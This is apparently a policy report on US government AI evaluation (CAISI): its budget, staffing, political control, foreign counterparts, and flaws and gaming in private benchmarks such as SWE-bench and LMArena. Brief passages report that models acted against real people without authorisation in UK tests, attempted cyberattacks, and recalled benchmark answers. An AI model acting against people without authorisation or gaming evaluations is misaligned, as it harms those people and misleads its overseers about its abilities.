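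Congress sometimes lets an agency ignore the usual pay scales for a few specialists. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 specialists this way. Their basic pay could be as high as the rate the law sets for the vice president, about $290,000. Paying 15 people at that rate would cost about $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the $20 million the bill authorises. Each would still earn less than the starting pay in many of Anthropic's job advertisements.

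Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for up to two years with a possible two-year extension. The act does not cover companies, which employ most of the people who know how frontier models work. The House bill would allow staff exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries, and would require the Commerce Secretary to report each year on staff shortages and on whether fellowships or temporary assignments could fill them. Borrowed staff cost little, but they leave just as they become useful, and they take with them what they know about the government's secret tests.

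Some experts accept the lower pay anyway. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Such a small group is vulnerable to departures. NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees in early 2025, and others took the government's offers to resign. The 2026 spending agreement requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs, which may slow cuts but does not stop people from resigning. CAISI's departures include a director who was removed within days of starting and his successor, who resigned. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The White House may also take three of CAISI's senior officials, as Reuters relayed in October.

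### What the runs cost

The clearest public figures on the cost of testing agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. In 2025 they ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. The median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range cost roughly 90 times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra and 230 times as much for GPT-6 Astra.

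These are still small sums for a government. If the median is close to the average, the two models' 23 completed runs on Zero Energy cost less than $7,000 in total. If ten specialists had worked full time for the five months it took to build the range, at $250,000 a year each including overheads, their time would have cost just over $1 million, about 150 times as much as the runs.

Computing may not stay so cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. The price of reaching any fixed score was falling quickly, but that does little to help an evaluator who has to test the newest model each time. After two years, the leaderboard's $40,000 bill would reach $360,000 if it tripled annually, or $13 million, nearly all of CAISI's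 money for 2026, if it grew 18-fold annually. That range is too wide for planning a budget, and an evaluator facing the upper end would cut the number of runs long before paying such a bill.

Spending less on a test can change its findings. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI argued in a briefing that any estimate of a model's cyber risk should be read alongside the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, while CAISI stops its hacking tests at 1 million weighted tokens. The two limits are not directly comparable because CAISI's tasks are shorter, but an evaluator with a small budget could easily conclude that a model is less dangerous than a better-funded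 evaluator would.

### Buying a host for open-weight models

When CAISI tests a closed model, the developer supplies the machines. For an open-weight model, CAISI has to find them, and in February 2026 NIST started looking for a company to do the work. It began with a "sources sought" notice, which asks companies what they could supply and commits the government to nothing. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, set out the plan:

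| Stage | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sources-sought notice | Companies describe what they could do | Replies due by 10 March 2026 |
| Request for quotation | Companies offer prices for a defined service | Planned for the second quarter of the fiscal year, January to March |
| Award | NIST chooses a supplier | Possible by the third quarter, April to June |

NIST wanted a supplier that could quickly set up newly released models, expand the service at short notice, keep it reliable, and show that it was running the models accurately. Gao and colleagues' tests of commercial services showed that the last requirement is hard to meet. A supplier that compressed a model to save money could lower the model's score without CAISI noticing. NIST also asked that the supplier keep none of the data, since the questions would again pass through a company's computers.

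NIST also planned to use the replies to help decide whether to reserve the contract for small businesses. Federal agencies often do this, which spreads public money more widely, but a small firm may have fewer of the chips that the largest models need.

NIST's schedule was quick, since it planned to ask for prices at most three weeks after the deadline for replies, but the purchase would still have taken about two to four months from notice to award. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and replaced it in August. CAISI therefore cannot buy hosting for one model at a time. It needs a contract already in place when a model appears, so it must commit money before anyone knows how many models there will be or how large they will be.

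It is unclear whether NIST ever awarded the contract. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 by early July, both on its own cloud servers, so it had some way to host large models whether or not the purchase went through.

### Partners instead of staff

A cooperative research and development agreement is a cheaper way to get work done, because a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data but cannot pay its partner. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement of this kind with OpenMined on confidential testing. The centre also worked with Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark DualChem.

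An unpaid partner needs its own reason to do the work. Scale sells testing services, so a joint benchmark with the government is good advertising. Such a company is unlikely to volunteer for a test that nobody would buy. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wants people to use its software, PySyft. If CAISI built its confidential tests on PySyft and OpenMined ran short of money, CAISI would have to maintain the software itself or start again. A paid contractor can fail too, but a contract at least lets the government specify what it needs and by when.

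CAISI is the supplier in an early 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out AI models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help GSA assess advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal work. The two also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

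This arrangement could give CAISI leverage that its voluntary agreements do not, because a paying customer can insist on tests, as DARPA did in 1987. GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A GSA spokesman did not answer FedScoop's questions about how the assessments would be scored or whether the public would see them. Buying power works only on companies that want the government's business, and only at the point of sale, which may be months after a model's release.

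### Bills to fund the centre

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the agency is for and how much it may receive, and an appropriation provides the money. CAISI has had an appropriation but no authorising law, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would supply the authorisation, at $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. The law would expire five years after enactment, so if enacted before October 2027, it would lapse during the last year it covers.

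The sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, along with another that would have lifted the limit of 15 specially paid experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes his explanation that it was not yet possible to know how much money the centre needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time. Both explanations could be true. According to ABC News, OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is an unusual request from a company whose models the centre tests.

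The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. This would let a small staff oversee more testing, because the auditors would do most of the work. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the American AI Security Act, doubts that outsiders can replace the government because he thinks they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

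If testing became compulsory, the government would need enough staff to finish its reviews on time. Under Gottheimer's bill, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in late November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's wider bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and most of them object to the draft's limits on state AI laws. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

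Appropriations are also late. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending* (2026). Such laws generally continue the previous year's spending, so CAISI began fiscal 2027 at about the 2026 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of its Commerce bill in mid-November.

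### The case for a small team

NIST's older programmes suggest that good evaluation need not be expensive. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars, and researchers around the world relied on its collections. CAISI has also done a lot on a small budget. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it finished its report on GLM-5.2 in 22 days. DSIT, the British department that houses UK AISI, says in its latest annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI counts evaluations and UK AISI counts models, so the totals cannot be used to rank them, but they provide no evidence that UK AISI runs six times as many tests on six times the budget.

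TREC cost little partly because its participants did most of the work at their own expense. Face recognition companies likewise pay to adapt their software to NIST's interface. By contrast, CAISI has to set up each open-weight model itself, read transcripts for cheating, and replace tests that have become too easy for the best models.

A few experts with tests ready to run can therefore assess a new model quickly and well, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Extra money is most useful for building new tests. If a range like Zero Energy costs about $1 million in staff time, building one test on that scale each year in each of cyber, biology, chemistry and agent security would cost about $4 million. That is 40% of CAISI's appropriation, and it doesn't include the cost of testing models.

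## Whether a government is a neutral referee

More money would let CAISI build more tests, but people would still have to believe it is impartial. NIST's older programmes earned that trust, but it is harder for CAISI to earn because the US government has much more at stake in frontier AI than it had in face recognition.

### What made NIST credible

Developers who did badly in NIST's face recognition tests had little reason to complain. NIST sold no competing product. It published the rules beforehand and gave every entrant the same interface, time limits and data. It published the scores regardless of who won, and companies agreed to this before they knew their results. NIST's reports carry a notice that naming a product does not mean NIST recommends it.

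Foreign companies got the same treatment. In 2017 NIST ran a face recognition contest for IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and the prizes went to a Chinese company, Yitu, and a Russian one, NtechLab. Two years later NIST's parent agency, the Commerce Department, put Yitu on its trade blacklist. The department's stated reason was the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not the accuracy of Yitu's software.

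The government had interests in these tests too. Police and border agencies were customers for face recognition, and DARPA was paying the contractors whose speech systems it tested. An interest is a problem when it makes the referee prefer one result over another. A border agency has to work with the face matcher it buys, so it wants an accurate score. NIST's mission includes promoting American industry, but a Chinese company could still come first in its tests.

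### Customer, regulator and rival

The government's dealings with Anthropic show how many interests it can now have in one developer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April 2026, which makes the government a customer. The government is also Anthropic's opponent in court, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, a move that a federal judge called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. In June the Commerce Department became Anthropic's regulator when it restricted two of the company's models. Throughout this period, CAISI, which is part of the same department, had an agreement to test Anthropic's models.

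The US government is also openly competing with China in AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for superintelligence and says, "We intend to win it." According to NIST, CAISI's aims include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking the competition with China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates".

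CAISI's findings are less partisan than Lutnick's summary of them. CAISI has reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on most tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Its estimate of the American lead shrank between those two reports.

It is also unclear which result the government would prefer. A wide gap between American and Chinese models supports the claim that America is winning, while a narrow one supports calls to restrict Chinese models. Officials were debating such restrictions in July 2026, when CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* relays a report that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to the blacklist that includes Yitu, but that officials who feared stifling innovation had prevailed.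 David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that restrictions would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

NIST has already given up equal treatment in one of its newer programmes, the GenAI Text Challenge, which admits only models of American origin.

### Chinese models in public, American models in private

In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's slides for its advisory committee quote this instruction in full on one page. On another, the quotation stops after "People's Republic of China", so an instruction about censorship reads like one about Chinese models in general. The slides list no matching instruction to publish evaluations of American models.

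Since it was renamed in June 2025, CAISI has published assessments of DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. These reports include American models for comparison. NIST's list of the centre's releases also has assessments of individual American models, but they date from when it was the AI Safety Institute and tested them jointly with its British counterpart.

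Much of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission, but American developers give it early access under agreements that provide for sharing the results confidentially. A developer might not sign if it expected the government to publish its model's failures.

Still, confidentiality gives American companies a protection that no entrant in FRTE has. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. They ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the report did not compare the two countries' safeguards. The report also averaged the best American models' results on its main tests, so readers cannot tell which company's model did worst.

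If Khanna is right that CAISI's latest reports leave out censorship, the one subject the directive names, then CAISI has not followed the directive closely either. In an August letter, he asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

### Who controls the centre

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had left the post by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account, in which anonymous sources said that the White House had pushed Burns out, that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior figures had not known of his selection in advance.

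The Commerce Department's on-record account was milder. According to Mitchell, the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The department did not explain why it had changed its mind, so its account does not rule out the Post's explanation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also blamed the link with Anthropic.

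There was a reasonable argument against Burns, since he would have overseen tests of Anthropic, his recent employer, and its rivals. He had given up his Anthropic shares, which weakens that argument. The department did not make the argument in the statement that Mitchell quotes, and the government was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

In May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. A Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that the White House ordered the removal while it completed the executive order. Neither account says that the agreements themselves ended.

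The Journal also reported, again citing anonymous sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order Trump had signed on 2 June. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, replying that the whole administration was working closely together. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

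The halt was not complete, because CAISI resumed its assessments of Chinese models in mid-July with GLM-5.2. An Associated Press story in November therefore overstated the case when it said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The record is consistent with a halt of about six weeks, or with one that covered only American models. The second would be more worrying, but the public would have seen little change, because CAISI had not been publishing separate assessments of American models before June either.

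According to two former officials cited in the same story, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

These reports give strong evidence of political control over who runs the centre and what it may publish, but none says that anyone changed a test result. Still, staff who saw a director lose his job in four days may well hesitate to report an unwelcome finding.

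### The June restrictions on Anthropic

CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence when the government acted against a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models, on national security grounds. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's concerns.

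CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But nobody from CAISI was on Politico's list, relayed by Transformer, of the officials who weighed in on the government's first response to Mythos. The list included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, three White House aides, and the official in charge of export controls. Transformer describes the restrictions as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

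Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the episode to personality clashes. A White House official told Axios that the government never wanted it to happen but "our hands were tied". That would be a good defence if the evidence left officials no choice, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did because CAISI has not published an assessment of either model.

CAISI had a larger role in what followed. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Politico report that Fall led the discussions with Anthropic about restoring access, although Transformer credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing the department to reopen it. CAISI's expertise probably helped determine what Anthropic had to do, but had much less influence on whether the government should act.

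NIST also left decisions to others in its older tests. It measures a face matcher's errors, and a border agency decides whether to buy the matcher. That division works well when the decision-makers use the measurement and disclose it. In June, however, nobody outside the government could tell which ability had crossed which threshold, or what had changed three weeks later.

### The unpublished framework

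Any developer can read FRTE's rules, down to the milliseconds allowed for each step. The White House, by contrast, had still not released the voluntary framework it finished in August, CBS News reported on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents.

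A small developer therefore cannot look up whether its next model would need a review. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials apply the same rules to a company they like and one they are fighting in court.

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If a threshold were published, developers could more easily stay just below it, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry Washington. The case for secrecy is even stronger for a way around a model's safeguards, because attackers could use it until the developer repaired the flaw. These reasons justify withholding test tasks, some thresholds and unrepaired flaws, but not how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or how a company can contest it.

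### France and South Korea

Other governments also judge models while backing developers of their own. In 2024 the French Ministry of Culture launched compar:IA, a site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers before learning the models' names. In November 2025 the government published a ranking based on the votes. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first, ahead of American models that beat it on most technical benchmarks.

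Critics found the result suspicious because France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, had invested in Mistral, and President Macron had urged people to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The government replied that the ranking reflected users' preferences and was neither an official recommendation nor a measure of technical performance.

The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength that best explains the votes:

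chance that voters prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If voters prefer A in 55 of 100 contests, A's strength is about 1.2 times B's (55 ÷ 45). A small but steady preference is therefore enough for first place, and it could come from more fluent French or a pleasanter layout as easily as from better answers. Voters cannot favour Mistral by name, because they vote before they see the names. The ministry also publishes data and code, so critics can recheck the calculation, but they cannot correct for who chooses to vote on a French government website. The government's defence is sound, but publishing a ranking on an official site encourages people to see it as a verdict on quality, and the government had reason to welcome that.

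The state's interest is more explicit in South Korea's contest, which is meant to choose companies to support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT selected five teams to build national foundation models, with government help in obtaining chips and data. It planned to test them about every six months and narrow the field to two by 2027. In the first round, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judges for 35 and users for 25.

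The ministry dropped two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver, the country's leading internet company, had scored well enough to continue. But the ministry ruled that its model was not independent enough, because its image-processing component used weights from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, and it then opened a place for a new one.

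The decision suggests that the ministry was not protecting the best-known company. However, the teams and their critics had argued for weeks beforehand over what counted as a model built "from scratch", so the rule that eliminated Naver was much less clear than the points system. The ministry wanted a model that was both strong and Korean, and it could not use benchmark scores to decide how much strength to give up for Korean origin.

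### Private testers and Britain

Private evaluators would bring different conflicts of interest, since many depend on developers for money or for access that developers can withdraw. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The White House would find it harder to remove the head of such a body, but the companies being tested would have more influence over it. A government is at least accountable to voters, legislators and courts.

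Britain offers better evidence that a state can report on powerful companies. UK AISI publishes results on American models by name, including the July tests in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people without authorisation. A former State Department official complained in Just Security that UK AISI had the opposite imbalance to CAISI, because its publications had covered only American systems until 2026.

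Britain has no state-backed national champion at the frontier, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the government wants investment from AI developers and access to their models. When ministers renamed UK AISI in February 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute still needs developers' consent to test models before release, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. Nobody has shown that an unwelcome finding was the reason, but a tester that needs developers' consent could lose access by publishing one.

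Two governments with different interests can check each other's work. CAISI and UK AISI separately reached similar estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier on cyber tasks. Britain has less reason than the United States to care how far Chinese models trail American ones, so the rough agreement is good evidence that politics did not distort CAISI's measurement. The check is imperfect because the two centres share testing software and could make the same errors. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for American models because CAISI does not publish its results for them.

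## How developers, universities and nonprofits came to run the leading benchmarks

The government's evaluators now depend partly on tests built outside the government. Four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came from OpenAI, New York University and the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the early 1990s, by contrast, researchers at universities and companies competed on data that DARPA and NIST had commissioned.

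### From commissioned tests to shared datasets

By the 2010s researchers no longer needed a government funder to organise a common task. They could download a dataset, run their own program on it and publish the score. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that university researchers released in 2009, became the best known of these datasets.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. They used data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and Facebook's researchers matched papers with datasets. More than half of the 43,140 uses they counted involved datasets from twelve institutions. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if researchers used every institution's datasets equally often and 1 if they all used one institution's. It had risen above 0.80.

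Universities shared this influence with companies and government bodies. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government alone had funded four of the eight leading face recognition datasets. Microsoft withdrew one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, after a privacy controversy. NIST avoided a similar controversy over its own face photographs by never releasing them.

Koch and colleagues also saw advantages in the new arrangement. When a rich institution pays to collect and label the data, poorer teams can compete. A field also has to concentrate on a few benchmarks to agree on what counts as progress. But researchers usually ran their own programs and reported their own scores, as the speech contractors had in 1987.

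### Developers choose what to report

Companies that enter FRTE agree, before seeing their results, to let NIST publish them, whereas language model developers see their scores before deciding which to announce. Recent launch reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no scores for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a mathematics test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Dropping these tests is reasonable, because the best models now all score too high on them to be told apart. But Indian developers' models do best on these two tests, so buyers have lost the easiest way to compare those models with frontier models. Developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons, according to the study.

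The study names GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI series as the tests that developers now favour. New York University researchers built GPQA-Diamond, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety made Humanity's Last Exam with the company Scale AI, and ARC Prize built the ARC-AGI series. No government agency built any of them, though these examples are not a full count of who owns the benchmarks in recent launches.

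*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that developers report most scores for frontier models, and that independent verification follows weeks to months after release. By then a newer model may have taken the lead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that developers often use unusual prompts, and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores.

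The benchmarks also contain many mistakes. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which came from five recent launch reports and from papers at a leading conference. The AI auditor found a major flaw, such as a wrong answer or a missing instruction, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety, the subject that matters most to government testers.

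These rates are rough, because the auditor makes mistakes too. The maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently fixed 21 flaws, and the auditor found 14 of them. It also reported ten problems not on their list, which may be false alarms or flaws the maintainers had missed. Still, when Wang and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the rankings changed and average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%.

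### SWE-bench

University researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each problem is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one. OpenAI published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark in launch reports.

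Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail for choosing another name.

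Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and the recent slowdown in scores may therefore have come from the test rather than the models. Models could still score above 83.6% by remembering answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes.

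OpenAI helped the field by paying for the audit and publishing examples that anyone can check. But it audited only problems that its own model had failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores and could not find tests that raise scores by accepting wrong fixes.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built, as the replacement. By July it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while five engineers reading each task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken.

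This second audit did look for lenient tests, and its results make the top score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The top-scoring model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so at least 75 of its passes were on broken tasks. Lenient tests are unlikely to explain them all, because "lenient" was the engineers' most common label for only 69 tasks (9.4%). To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have guessed requirements that the prompt left out, or already known them.

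No single body could retire SWE-bench Verified for everyone. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs the 484 problems that work on its machines. CAISI included the benchmark in its DeepSeek evaluation more than two months after OpenAI had stopped using it. The benchmark's original maintainers run their own leaderboard, and in February they tested the current models with the same simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the models' developers, but noted that the maintainers seldom update the leaderboard.

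OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced programmers write from scratch. It had earlier cited its own GDPval as an example to follow, because experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private tasks should be less prone to contamination. But if developers follow that example, more of the tests in launch reports will belong to the companies launching the models.

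### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public only that December, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch admitted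 that it should have told them.

OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

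Later results allow a rough check for an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems whose solutions Epoch withheld.

| Part of the benchmark | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch holds back | GPT-5.4 Pro, first group | GPT-5.4 Pro, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52% | 42% |
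| Tier 4, the hardest | 28 | 20 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but this test could detect only a large gain. With 237 and 53 problems, the standard error of the difference in Tiers 1–3 is about 7.5 percentage points, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

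The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes of June 2026, when Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, which saturated three months later, 19 of the original 50 problems had to be corrected or removed. Hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found these errors, because the problems were secret.

Epoch AI has changed its terms for a newer set of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to grant that access uniformly and never exclusively. This is much closer to NIST's practice, except that NIST does not charge.

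### LMArena

LMArena ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one, much as on the French government's compar:IA site. LMArena began as a university project called Chatbot Arena and became a company in 2025.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of favouring a few developers by letting them test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta had tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

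If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. New votes after release would gradually correct the inflated score, but the developer would also have learned what voters like. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the model it released to the public.

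The second complaint was about data. The paper estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Developers can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. In an experiment, even limited extra data improved results by up to 112% in relative terms on a test set of the same kind of questions. A gain of 112% would raise a model's win rate from 20% to about 42%.

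LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, so a company that submitted more was not receiving special treatment. That is a fair point, but a large company can afford to build 27 versions and a university group usually can't. FRTE, by contrast, accepts one submission per track every four months from each developer. LMArena also disputed some of the paper's numbers and said that it published scores only for models that developers released, although Meta's tuned version had appeared on the leaderboard under nearly the same name as the public one.

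### ARC Prize

ARC Prize keeps its best puzzles hidden and runs the tests itself, so it comes closest to NIST's method. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. A long game can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, so the score depends on how the harness stores and condenses earlier moves.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which does not depend on any one developer's software. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test.

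Both scores can be right. Comparing models requires the same harness for each, as CAISI uses in its agent tests, but a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software may learn more from the higher score. ARC Prize handled this well by publishing and labeling both scores, but it could not control which one OpenAI advertised.

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation compared American and Chinese models partly on puzzles that the government neither wrote nor controlled. These came from ARC Prize's hidden ARC-AGI-2 set, the only one of the nine benchmarks to test abstract reasoning. CAISI called the set uncontaminated, although it noted that "semi-private" tasks may have reached a limited number of third parties. It also averaged the results differently from ARC Prize, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

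### What the new owners took from NIST

The table compares the four benchmarks with FRTE.

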